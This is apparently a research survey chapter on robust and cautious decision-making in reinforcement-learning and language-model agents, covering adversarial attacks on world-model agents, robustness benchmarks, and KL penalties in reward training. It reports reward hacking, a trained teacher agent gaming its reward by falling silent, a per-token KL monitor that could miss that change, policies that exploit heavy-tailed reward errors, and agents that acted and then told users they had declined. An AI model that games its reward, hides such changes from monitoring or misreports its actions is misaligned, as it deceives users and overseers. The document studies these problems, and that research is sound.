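The agents in the previous test map observations to actions without predicting what will happen next. Agents in the Dreamer family instead learn a world model from images and train on its predictions. An actor network chooses actions, and a critic network estimates the value of the agent's situation. Both networks take as input an internal state that the agent updates with each new image.

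*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that tests attacks on four such agents across 20 robot-arm and movement tasks. The attacker had full access to each finished agent and could make small changes to the images. It computed each change from the agent's gradients, aiming at one of five internal targets, and did not learn a strategy over many runs. None of the four agents had robust training, so the results show what such training would have to fix.

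Zhang and colleagues counted which target did the most damage in each of the 80 combinations of agent and task:

| What the attacker tried to do | Combinations in which this did most damage |
|---|---|
| Lower the critic's estimate of value | 32 |
| Make the choice of action more random | 28 |
| Move the choice of action away from the normal one | 12 |
| Move the internal state away from the normal one | 4 |
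| Make the new image conflict with the model's prediction | 4 |

This does not show which part fails first. Every attack enters through the image and passes through the internal state that the actor and critic share, so an attack aimed at the critic can disrupt the actor too. It must disrupt the actor to cause any harm, because the actor does not use the critic when it chooses an action. The most damaging attack made the agent's estimate of its own prospects as pessimistic as possible, but the agent performed its task badly rather than becoming careful.

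The timing of attacks also mattered. On four movement tasks, Zhang and colleagues averaged the original Dreamer agent's score over several attack strengths, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. When the attacker altered every frame to conflict with the model's prediction, the average was 0.59, compared with 0.91 for random noise. Attacking only the first half of a run gave 0.75, and attacking only the second half gave 0.80. An early attack has more time to build up effects, and the agent's internal state can stay wrong after the false images stop. When the attacker altered only one frame in four, the score was 0.95, apparently because the true images in between corrected the agent's internal state.

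Keeping the agent's parameters secret would give limited protection. On one reaching task, Zhang and colleagues computed attacks against one Dreamer variant and used them on the other three. The attacks removed about three-quarters of the full score on average.

Filtering the images before the agent saw them, either with JPEG compression or by replacing each pixel with the median of nearby pixels, restored part of the lost score. Much of this benefit disappeared when the attacker took the filter into account.

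A filter can also lower an agent's score more than an attack does. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, added seven defences of this kind to agents with ordinary training and attacked them using the agents' own gradients. One defence detects suspicious observations and replaces them with the last one that seemed normal. In a simulated moon landing with no defence, one agent kept 79% of its normal score under a simple attack. With the detector on, its score was about −200% of normal. In a driving task, attacks barely affected one agent, but the detector cut its score by about 85%. Averaging the last three observations worked better in the landing task, where it raised another agent's score from 59% to 75% of normal under the attack that hurt that agent most. However, it nearly halved the driving agent's score.

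The detector comes close to caution in the fourth sense, since it keeps the agent from acting on unfamiliar input. But a lander in mid-air cannot wait for a better observation, so when the detector rejects the latest observation, the agent has to steer using an old one.

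## Do robust agents withstand ordinary changes between training and deployment?

Robust agents usually outperform standard ones when conditions change between training and deployment, but their scores still fall substantially when the change is large. Most such changes involve no attacker, as when a robot's joints wear, its load gets heavier, or its commands arrive late. The attackers in the previous section searched for an agent's weakest point, so an agent could fail those tests and still cope with ordinary changes.

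*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 14 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones on simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Eight of the robust algorithms and four of the standard ones learn offline, from a fixed record of past behaviour. The rest learn online, by practising in a simulator. The researchers trained each algorithm five times from different random starting points, then ran each trained agent, with no further learning, for 20 episodes in every test condition.

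Each of the 220 test conditions changes one thing, such as gravity, friction or the strength of a robot's motors. For the three walking and running robots, the changes come in four levels, from 10% to 40%. On most tasks, an agent that acts at random would score 0, and an expert or another strong reference agent would score 100.

The robust group led the standard group by 10.3 points at the mildest level but by only 5.1 at the strongest, where both groups scored far lower.

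The lead probably narrows because these methods mainly prepare agents for conditions close to normal. One of them, domain randomisation, gives the agent slightly different physics in each training episode. For the walking and running robots, the benchmark's version varied each quantity by up to 10%, so only the mildest tests fell within the range the agent had trained on.

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar limit. Their agent learns a world model and uses it to generate whole runs that go badly. The imagined opponent can make a run at most 1/alpha times as likely, or ten times at an alpha of 0.1. Agents trained on these runs handled changes in mass, friction and gravity better than most rivals, and lost little or no performance in normal conditions. In some tasks they still did badly under extreme changes. Foffano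 and colleagues suspect this happened because the generated runs had to be plausible under the training physics, so the agent seldom met the situations that extreme physics produces.

*RobustRLlib* found that robust agents had their biggest lead over ordinary ones under mild changes. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) reports the opposite pattern in a toy problem with five states and three steps, where all the robust policies beat the ordinary one only once the change was fairly large.

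Part of the 10.3-point lead arises because some robust methods are built on better standard algorithms. Compared with the algorithms they were built on, the two families of online robust methods gained 5.5 and 6.6 points on average over all levels. Even these gains may overstate the benefit of robustness, because ATLA, which trains an agent against an adversary that falsifies its observations, trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO, the standard algorithm it builds on, trained for 2 million.

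### Intended targets and actual strengths

Each robust method targets a particular kind of change, but the target only partly predicts where the method does well. Chen, Hu and colleagues tried 22 further disturbances on a one-legged hopping robot. Among the online methods, domain randomisation did best against altered physics, which it targets, and also when commands arrived late. A version of ATLA with a memory of recent steps is meant to handle false observations. It did best against those, but also when something altered the agent's actions. No offline method led consistently. These results come from one robot, and the rankings could change with another task or other disturbances.

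Real deployments often change several things at once, so the researchers tested the hopping robot under combined changes, using ranges from a published humanoid robot project. Friction could drop to 38% of normal, body weight and motor strength varied by up to a fifth, the motors became noisy, the robot was shoved occasionally, and commands arrived 8 to 16 milliseconds late. The strongest online method and the strongest offline method both fell below half their normal scores. Delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, since a balancing robot falls over if it corrects itself too late.

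Both methods also fell below half in a combined test with a robot arm that pushes an object. That test was much harsher, with the weight of the arm's parts ranging from 3% of normal to 32 times normal, and it would be surprising if any agent had coped.

The size of a change does not reliably predict how much harm it does. Chen, Hu and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, on putting a battery into a computer mouse. Blurring the images altered them by only 13% but cut performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered them about seven times as much but barely affected performance. This model had no robust training, but the result matters for designers who set a limit on the changes a robust agent should prepare for. If the limit is measured in pixels and is large enough to cover the harmless change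 in brightness, it would also allow far more blur than in this test, and the agent would prepare for much more than the designer intended.

### High scores with unsafe behaviour

Chen, Hu and colleagues measured safety separately from these scores, on a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer. An episode counts as a success if the drawer opens more than 30 centimetres. It counts as safe if the total penalty for straining the arm's joints towards their limits stays below a fixed threshold. All 14 main test conditions were outside the training range, with changes such as stickier handles, heavier cabinets or slower commands.

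SPiDR and PPO with domain randomisation both opened the drawer in about 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR stayed within the joint budget in 84% of episodes, compared with 0% for PPO.

Training under varied physics made the first agent very good at opening drawers in those conditions, but gave it no reason to protect its joints, because its reward did not include them. As in the earlier example of the stolen customer records, an agent that doubts its world model protects only what its payoff includes.

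SPiDR also trains under varied physics, but it must keep the average joint cost within the budget. It adds a penalty to that cost wherever its simulators disagree about what will happen next, so the agent prefers movements with predictable results. This is roughly caution in the first sense, a preference for outcomes with little spread. Because the limit applies to the average, individual episodes can exceed it, and 16% did.

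It is unclear how much of the 84% comes from doubt, because the comparison does not include an agent with the joint limit but without the doubt. Such an agent might have done nearly as well.

The result was similar but less extreme in a second task, with a walking humanoid. When commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the two highest-scoring policies stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes.

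### Doubt inside a model learned from fixed data

An offline agent cannot try out actions during training. If it plans with a world model learned from recorded data, it tends to pick actions whose results the model overestimates. One remedy is to let an adversary change the model.

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) turned this idea into a practical algorithm. The algorithm first fits a model to the record. It then alternates between improving the agent's policy inside the model and changing the model to make that policy do worse, while still requiring the model to predict the recorded data well. In the underlying theory, the adversary can pick any model whose predictions stay close to those of the fitted model, as measured by the squared total variation distance averaged over the record. Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one prediction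 into the other.

Suppose a record has 10,000 entries, and one of them is the deletion of a storage volume. If the adversary completely changes the prediction for that deletion, it adds 0.0001 to the average. The same change to an action that fills half the record would add 0.5. Changing the prediction for an action that never appears adds nothing, so the adversary can make the predicted outcome as disastrous as possible, and the agent will avoid that action.

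This is caution in the fourth sense, avoiding actions that have never been taken. The protection is weaker in practice than in theory, because a trained adversary may never find the worst model. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the protection also weakens once the record contains a precedent, such as engineers safely deleting staging volumes.

The theory guarantees that, with high probability, the worst-case value is no higher than the policy's true value in the world that produced the data. The method guards against gaps in that data but not against later changes. If gravity or the storage system changes afterwards, the real world may lie outside the adversary's set, even for familiar actions.

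Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the adversary but change how it and the agent learn. RAMBO holds each one fixed while it updates the other. The newer method, ROMBRL, updates the agent by accounting for how the adversary will respond, given the limit on it. On one walking task, this scored much higher than updating the two in turns.

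ROMBRL limits the adversary by KL divergence, averaged over the record. It measures the divergence in the same direction as the "likelihood" sets described earlier, which allow new outcomes.

Chen, Xu and colleagues tested the finished agents with and without random noise in the robots' movements. The noise had a standard deviation of 5% of each change in the robot's state. The table gives average scores over nine tasks.

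| Method | Designed to be robust? | Score without noise | Score with noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | Yes | 92.8 | 93.4 | +0.6% |
| MOBILE | No | 95.9 | 85.3 | −11.1% |
| RORL | Yes | 89.5 | 78.7 | −12.1% |
| CQL | No | 80.4 | 77.5 | −3.6% |
| COMBO | No | 89.3 | 72.2 | −19.1% |
| EDAC | No | 93.0 | 68.3 | −26.6% |
| RAMBO | Yes | 82.7 | 66.0 | −20.2% |

ROMBRL scored about three points below the best method in normal conditions and eight points above the next best with noise. Among the other methods, the label "robust" was a poor predictor of how well they handled noise. RAMBO, which has that label, lost a fifth of its score when noise was added, while CQL, a standard algorithm, lost less than a twentieth. With noise, RAMBO averaged about 80 on seven of the tasks and scored below 20 on the other two, which both used the same two-legged walker.

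The drops for the other methods may not be exact, because their noise-free scores come from a public code library rather than from the same trained agents. Also, 5% noise that averages out to zero is a milder test than a 40% change in gravity. In a harder test, where the agents had to steer the plasma in a simulated fusion reactor, ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47, compared with 68 for CQL and 168 for RAMBO.

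### Using a KL budget directly

*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the budget rule itself to offline learning. (In *RobustRLlib*, "DR" stands for domain randomisation, a different method.) Like RAPO, DR-SAC uses the budget rule's Lagrange formula, with a small neural network to predict theta. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards an agent for keeping its actions somewhat random as well as for doing the task.

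The formula needs an average over possible next states. A robot's record almost never contains exactly the same situation and action twice, so the agent cannot estimate this average by counting what followed. Cui and colleagues instead train a generative network to produce plausible next states. Chen, Xu and colleagues' theory derives the adversary's limit from the size of the record, but for robots it assumes many observations of each exact situation and action, which the record almost never contains. Their experiments suggest choosing the limit to match the disturbance the designer expects.

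Cui and colleagues trained agents in normal conditions and then changed physical properties, sensor readings or actions. These are some of the larger gains and one smaller one:

| Task | Change in deployment | Result for DR-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | Length changed by 20% | 35% better than SAC |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Strong sensor noise | Over 75% better than SAC |
| Landing a spacecraft | Engine power changed by 20% | 240 points, all others below 180 |
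| Landing a spacecraft | Engine power cut by 30% | 9.8 times SAC's score |
| Running on two legs | Damping of the back leg's joints changed by up to 50% | Over 6,300 points, while SAC fell below 5,950 |

The ratio of 9.8 makes the difference look larger than it is. If DR-SAC scored no more than the 240 points it had reached under the smaller change, SAC scored at most about 25, and small changes in a score that close to zero can change the ratio greatly. Still, only DR-SAC was landing reasonably well.

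The choice of budget is a bigger concern. For each task, Cui and colleagues tried several budgets and kept the one that gave the best robustness. The budgets they kept were between 0.2 and 0.75 nats. A designer who doesn't know what will change in deployment can't choose a budget this way.

The KL guarantee does not explain the results on the running robot either, because the robot's simulator has no random shocks. The spread that nature reweights comes from uncertainty in the generative network's predictions. Preparing for errors in those predictions also seems to help when the robot's joints are changed, but no theorem guarantees this.

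### Why robust methods gain less from fixed data

In *RobustRLlib*, the offline robust methods improved less on their underlying algorithms than the online ones did. One offline method that trains against false observations gained 3.8 points. Three that generate imagined futures from a learned model gained 2.5 on average, and one that rewrites parts of the recorded data lost 0.1. The uncertainty ranges for the last two figures include zero.

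An offline agent learns from a fixed record, which may contain nothing that resembles the change. An online agent can practise with weak motors, but an offline agent whose record comes entirely from a robot with healthy motors has to rely on its model's predictions about weak ones, and doubting those predictions more does not give it the missing experience.

Standard offline algorithms are also pessimistic already. They lower their value estimates or stay close to recorded behaviour to avoid overrating actions that are rare in the data. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that this conservatism limits what a robust method can gain. CQL's small loss under noise fits that explanation, since CQL is designed to give unfamiliar actions low value estimates. But EDAC is also pessimistic, and it lost more than a quarter of its score.

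The benchmark is weak evidence about the two adversarial methods described above. Its version of ROMBRL switched off the step that accounts for how the adversary will respond, which is the method's main new idea. Its version of RAMBO set the adversary's weight to zero on the two-legged walker, so nothing made the model pessimistic there.

### Changes that arrive while the agent is working

In nearly all of these tests, the new conditions are in place when an episode starts and stay the same until it ends. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such changes from ones that arrive during ongoing work. Very few tests of robust agents introduce the change partway through.

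*RobustRLlib* tests the hopping robot under 22 single disturbances, three of which vary over time. In one, the motors gradually lose 20% of their strength; in another, their strength rises and falls in a cycle; and in the third, something shoves the robot every 250 steps. The headline results average these three with other changes to the physics. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time, so even the gradual loss of strength is over quickly.

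Other studies change conditions over longer periods, but their agents keep learning throughout. *RE-SAC* (2026) resets gravity every 20,000 steps during training, to anything from a thousandth of normal to a thousand times normal. Its method did better than its rivals in the worst quarter of conditions on one robot, but no method was preferable on all the robots. *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a grid world slippery halfway through a run, so that the agent slides sideways on half to three-quarters of its moves. Every method, including the one designed for such shifts, did worse on more slippery grids. Wibowo and colleagues tested standard algorithms in small grid worlds that changed mid-run, and the ranking depended on what had changed.

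These experiments measure how fast an agent relearns, so they provide little evidence on whether worst-case planning protects an agent that has stopped learning, like the robust agents in the main benchmark.

The timing of a change does not by itself affect a frozen agent with no memory, which reacts to weak motors the same way on its first day and its three-hundredth. But a change that arrives mid-task can leave the agent in a situation it would never have entered under the new conditions, such as moving at full speed on a floor that has just become wet. The version of ATLA with memory can use its last 100 steps, which may let it recognise a lasting disturbance, though on the hopping robot those steps cover less than a second. An agent that keeps learning can use much more experience, but if its doubt shrinks as its predictions succeed, a long run of accurate predictions will delay its reaction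 to a change.

To test this directly, researchers could train agents robustly, run them in normal conditions for a long time, and then change something without warning. Wibowo and colleagues have proposed suitable measurements: the immediate drop in performance, the time the agent takes to recover, and the level it finally reaches. For a robot or a database, the immediate drop may matter most, because some early losses are permanent.

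## How does the rule carry over to language-model agents?

Developers already use a KL penalty when they train many language models, but its purpose differs from that of the penalty in the multiplier rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that predicts these preferences, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The KL penalty keeps the trained model's behaviour close to that of the base model it started from, whereas the penalty in the multiplier rule limits how far nature can depart from the agent's beliefs.

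| | Policy penalty in RLHF | Multiplier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | maximum over π of { E_π[r] − b · KL(π, π0) } | maximum over actions of the minimum over Q of { E_Q[u] + theta · KL(Q, P) } |
| Who pays the penalty | The agent, for departing from the base model π0 | Nature, for departing from the world model P |
| Effect of a larger penalty | The agent behaves more like the base model | The agent trusts its world model more |
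| What it protects against | Behaviour that the base model rarely shows | Bad outcomes that P makes too unlikely |

Here π is the trained model's policy (the probability it gives each answer), r is the reward model's score, and b is the penalty per nat. The two solutions have the same form, but their exponents have opposite signs. The best policy is proportional to π0 · exp(r/b), which shifts probability towards high scores, while the worst-case distribution is proportional to P · exp(−u/theta), which shifts it towards low payoffs.

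Suppose a base model responds to a full disk by deleting a storage volume 1% of the time and asking an engineer otherwise, and the reward model scores deletion 10 and asking 5. The trained model deletes 2.7% of the time with b at 5, and 60% of the time with b at 1. The penalty discourages deletion only because the base model seldom deletes. If the base model deleted 99% of the time, the same penalty would help preserve that behavior. The multiplier rule depends on what deletion might lead to, not on how often anyone has deleted volumes.

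The policy penalty does not correct the reward either. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a model kept near its base still maximises the same flawed score, but over fewer policies. It also notes that some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty.

### Doubt about the reward

When a language model writes an answer, its actions have predictable effects, because each new token (a word or part of one) simply joins the text. The uncertain part is how good the answer is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, therefore apply the multiplier rule to the reward. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over scores, which might come from several separately trained reward models. Nature can distort that distribution at a penalty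 of b per nat, so an answer's effective reward is

−b · log E[exp(−r/b)]

This number then replaces r in the policy formula. An answer with an uncertain reward gets a lower effective reward than one with the same average reward but no uncertainty.

For example, eight of ten reward models might give answer A a score of 10 while the other two give it 0, and all ten might give answer B a score of 6. B's effective reward is then 6 at every b, while A's changes with b, as the table shows. The last column uses the approximation mean − variance/(2b) from the earlier discussion of the multiplier rule.

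| b | Effective reward of A | Approximation for A |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | −0.9 |

At b = 5, the exact formula ranks B first, but the approximation ranks A first. At b = 1, the approximation falls below all ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of a distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five reward models.

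Developers had already tried averaging an ensemble's scores, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that the first method corresponds to an infinite b, the second to a b near zero, and the third to a normal distribution of scores. They also show that pessimism depends on a modeling choice. If exp(r/b) instead stands for the probability that an answer is "optimal", Bayesian averaging gives +b · log E[exp(r/b)], which raises the effective reward of uncertain answers. Answer A would then be worth 9.1 when b is 5.

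For simplicity, the paper uses the same b for the policy penalty and for doubt about the reward, though it says the two need not be equal. Sharing b is awkward because a designer who raises it to keep the model closer to its base also makes the model trust the reward more.

The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show whether the full formula reduces reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what people wanted. It cites earlier tests of the special cases. In 2024, Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same that year, but noted that the members of an ensemble can share failures. If all ten reward models overrate flattery equally, their scores show no spread, and the formula deducts nothing, whatever the value of b.

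Other forms of pessimism about the reward have more direct evidence. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained the reward model itself to give lower scores where it might be overestimating. The policy did better without the KL penalty when trained with this model, though it did much better with the penalty when trained with an ordinary reward model. When pessimism about the reward works well, it may make the KL penalty unnecessary.

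*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a max-min rule. It assumes that, under a trusted reference policy, the true reward has a known correlation with the agent's score, then chooses the policy that does best under the worst reward consistent with that correlation. Suppose a new policy raises the score by two standard deviations, and its chi-squared divergence from the reference (the average squared probability ratio, minus one) is 8. If the correlation is 0.9, the true reward is guaranteed to improve by at least 0.9 standard deviations, but if it is 0.5, the true reward could fall by 0.7. In five environments prone to reward hacking, agents trained this way had better worst-case returns than agents trained with an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference. But the designer has to know the correlation, and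 the agents were trained for the same kind of worst case that the test measured.

The multiplier rule's exponential weights also appear in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026), which uses a KL budget to give more weight to the parts of answers where the training loss is high. This changes which examples the model learns most from, but involves no beliefs about what an action will cause.

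### When errors in the reward have a heavy tail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a serious limit of the policy penalty. It treats the score as the sum of an answer's true usefulness and an error. It proves that if the error makes scores heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a given score falls more slowly than exponentially as that score rises, some policies get arbitrarily high average scores while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. These policies may be no more useful than the base model.

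The proof uses a policy that very occasionally chooses answers with extreme errors. If the chance of an error above L is 1/L³ under the base model, a policy could copy the base model except in one answer in 10,000, where it picks an answer with an error above a million. The average score rises by at least 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.003 nats. Picking errors above a billion in one answer in 10 million raises the score by a similar amount and reduces the divergence to about 0.000005 nats.

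This trick fails when the error has a light tail. If the error is exponentially distributed with an average of 10, a policy needs at least 7.6 nats to raise that average by 100. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty makes the trained model more and more useful if usefulness and error are independent and light-tailed and meet some further conditions. They doubt that usefulness and error are independent in practice.

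The reward models they tested showed little sign of the problem. The scores of two open models looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would fool one of the models. A policy that 1% of the time produced the best string they found would diverge from the base model by about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and ordinary training may never find them.

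In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which Atar and colleagues used to get better bounds for rare events. In the example with errors above a million, the version that uses the squared probability ratio gives a divergence of about 23 nats instead of 0.003. A policy limited to 0.003 nats on that measure could raise the average error by at most 0.05. Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiments included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward model. The stronger Rényi penalties limited extreme scores better than KL did and kept the score more closely in line with a separate measure of quality.

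The multiplier rule has a related weakness at the other end of the distribution. When a single answer's reward is uncertain, a heavy tail of very low possible rewards makes its effective reward minus infinity, just as heavy-tailed losses under P do for any other action. A heavy tail of very high rewards does no harm, because exp(−r/b) is close to zero when r is very high. For answers with a heavy tail of low rewards, Hahami and colleagues suggest using the average of the worst few per cent of scores instead.

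Doubt about the reward could even fix the problem that Kwa and colleagues found, provided the uncertainty grows with the score. With b = 5, an answer that scores a million points with a standard deviation of 10,000 loses ten million.

### When the base model is itself unsure

The policy penalty can also fail because the base model only approximates the people it imitates. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a base model that predicts a trusted person's actions by Bayes' rule. In an unfamiliar situation, such a model must give some probability to actions the person would never take, because it has no data that rule them out. A trained agent can then make those actions much more likely. If the base model gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000, the agent can raise it to one half with a KL divergence of only about 2.8 nats, even if the trusted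 person would never delete anything.

Their main theorem uses an argument like Cohen and Hutter's about trap models. For every model of the trusted person, there is another that behaves identically until some event first happens and then maximises the reward. If describing the switch takes 40 extra bits, an agent that waits for the event and then maximises the reward has a total KL divergence of at most about 28 nats from the base model. More training data doesn't lower this figure for a given event. It only rules out events that have already happened, and simple new ones keep occurring.

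Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral. They trained agents to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded them when the student's replies sounded positive. Each agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The agents learned to say nothing, because silence from the teacher tended to produce silence from the student, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, since the base model also predicts more silence once a conversation has gone quiet. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the base model's to those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

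In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common as in shorter ones, although the average divergence per token was lower. A developer who monitors only the average per token could therefore miss the change. The experiment used a weak agent and a simple reward, and it didn't test whether an agent would wait for an unprecedented event.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The new base policy keeps every sufficiently plausible model of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose one model assigns 70% to the person copying a volume and 30% to stopping work, while another assigns 60% to copying, 20% to stopping and 20% to deleting. The new policy assigns 60% to copying, 20% to stopping, zero to deleting and the remaining 20% to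 asking for help.

If the true model of the trusted person is on the list and stays plausible, the new policy never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent that stays within a given KL budget of the policy therefore stays within the same budget of the person. For example, such an agent will never delete a volume if the person never would. However, the plausible models may disagree so much that the agent can hardly act without help. Nobody has found a practical way to compute such a policy for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

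An open-minded base model weakens the policy penalty because the agent can exploit any harmful action the base model allows, whereas the multiplier rule gets stronger with an open-minded world model, since the rule can give extra weight to any disaster that P allows. The multiplier rule would not have fixed the teacher's flawed reward, though. The silent teacher reliably earned 0.5 for each empty reply, so doubt about outcomes would have given it little reason to speak.

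### Agents that defer when they are unsure

Researchers have tested simpler ways to make language-model agents defer when they are uncertain. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) let a small, cheap model choose each action and passed the decision to a larger model when the small one's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. They measured uncertainty by how low a probability the small model assigned to the words of its chosen action. The table shows results on simulated household tasks, with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

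| Agent | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68% | $9 |
| Passes on decisions at random | 77% | $14 |
| Passes on decisions when unsure | 81% | $16 |
| Large model alone | 78% | $45 |

The agent deferred about 15% of its decisions to the large model. Random deferral achieved most of the improvement, and the uncertainty measure added only about four percentage points. In a maze task, the two models together completed 95% of episodes, compared with 99% for the large model alone. On the household tasks, the small model often became unsure only late in an episode, after it had already gone wrong. Help may then come too late if an earlier action was irreversible.

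In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a separate controller, SURE-Act, to choose between asking the user, searching for information, taking a reversible action and taking an irreversible one. For training data, they copied the environment at 1,036 decision points, tried each available option and recorded what happened. The controller predicts task success, interaction cost and the risk of a critical error (an irreversible action without the required authorisation), then picks the option with the highest predicted utility.

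On unfamiliar tasks, SURE-Act raised the benchmark score by 0.02 to 0.06, depending on the underlying model, although for two of the three models the gain could be due to the choice of tasks. In a separate comparison, it lowered interaction cost by 0.07. But critical errors became more common in every evaluation that reported them, possibly because each intervention lasts only one turn. In the training data, critical errors followed about 4% of the questions that the researchers made the agent ask, because the agent then acted on its own. When the controller was used throughout a task instead, the score fell by 0.07.

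Language-model agents use an uncertainty threshold or predicted utility instead of the multiplier rule. Thresholds need a reliable measure of uncertainty, and common measures are often poor. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three measures on customer-service tasks with two language models. The measures ranked a failed run as more uncertain than a successful one between 47% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

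An agent may also notice a problem and carry on. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should complete one and decline or ask for clarification on the other. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should complete and 59% of the tasks where they should decline or ask. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, though stronger models have come out since.

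When the problem appeared only during a task, 74% of the failures to stop came after the warning sign had appeared in a tool's output. Agents were no more likely to stop when a task involved changing data than when it involved only reading it. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have stopped, they took the action and then told the user they had declined.

A rule that works through beliefs needs the agent to act on those beliefs, and language models may not do so reliably. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared agents' actions in a text-based grid world with their estimated beliefs and preferences, and found evidence that the actions did not always follow from them. Making a language model's predictions more pessimistic may therefore not change what it does.

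### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have applied the multiplier rule to a language-model agent's world model. The closest tests either used other kinds of agents, such as the simulated robots that learned from fixed data, or covered only uncertainty about the reward. Measuring uncertainty about the reward would not have shown the PocketOS agent whether the storage volume was shared.

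A controller like SURE-Act could make such a test possible, because it chooses the type of action itself instead of relying on the language model to act on its own predictions. Suppose an irreversible command has utility 1 with probability 0.95 and −1 with probability 0.05, while asking has a certain utility of 0.8. The command's expected utility is 0.9, so a controller that maximises expected utility runs it. Under the multiplier rule with theta at 1, the command's value falls to about 0.72, so the controller asks.

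A designer could get the same choice without the rule by lowering the payoff of an error from −1 to below −3. A useful experiment would therefore compare the rule with an ordinary controller that penalises errors more heavily, and count critical errors as well as completed tasks. It would also need far more data on accidents. SURE-Act's 3,115 recorded outcomes include roughly 130 critical errors, but an accident with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would probably not appear in a sample of that size.

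## What does caution cost, and can others exploit it?

A cautious agent passes up some good results, and other people can exploit its caution if they gain when it stops. Economists were the first to raise the problem of missed gains, in objections to max-min choice. Only some of these objections also apply to the multiplier rule, because in a one-off choice it leads to the same decisions as maximizing expected utility with a particular aversion to risk.

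### When an unlikely model decides

In *Robust Control Made Simple*, Svensson (2000) studied a central bank that knows only ranges for how persistent inflation is and how strongly output affects inflation. Whatever policy the bank chose, the model in which it performed worst lay at the edge of these ranges. The bank's choice therefore depended on where someone had set the limits of the ranges, and Svensson warned that "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome".

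In the earlier worked example, the risky action pays 10 or −100 and the safe action pays 5, so the risky action is worse on average once the chance of disaster passes about 4.5%. A max-min agent that considers chances from 0 to 4% takes the risk, but one that considers chances from 0 to 5% refuses it, even if nearly all the evidence points to 1%.

In *Policymaking under uncertainty*, Barlevy replies that anyone who calls a model unlikely is using probabilities that the decision maker, by assumption, doesn't have. The paper illustrates this with a puzzle that Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker wakes in a dense forest, one mile from a long straight road, and has forgotten which way the road lies. Walking a mile in any direction and then following a circle around the starting point finds the road within 7.28 miles. The best possible guarantee is 6.40 miles, but the path that achieves it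 skips shortcuts that would check many directions quickly. The hiker can't reject that path on the grounds that trying every wrong direction first is unlikely, because the hiker has no probabilities for where the road lies.

The reply works better for the hiker than for an AI agent. The road must lie somewhere on the circle, but a designer has to choose which models the agent considers, and Svensson's complaint was about that choice.

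The multiplier rule has no edge of this kind, since nature can choose any distribution that P allows, subject to the penalty. An unlikely disaster can still dominate the choice, as in the worked example at theta 20, but a designer can reduce this effect by raising theta.

Svensson also objected that the bank commits to a policy forever, when it could first watch the economy and learn. The same objection applies to any rule with a level of doubt fixed in advance, including the multiplier rule with a constant theta.

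### Trades that guarantee a loss

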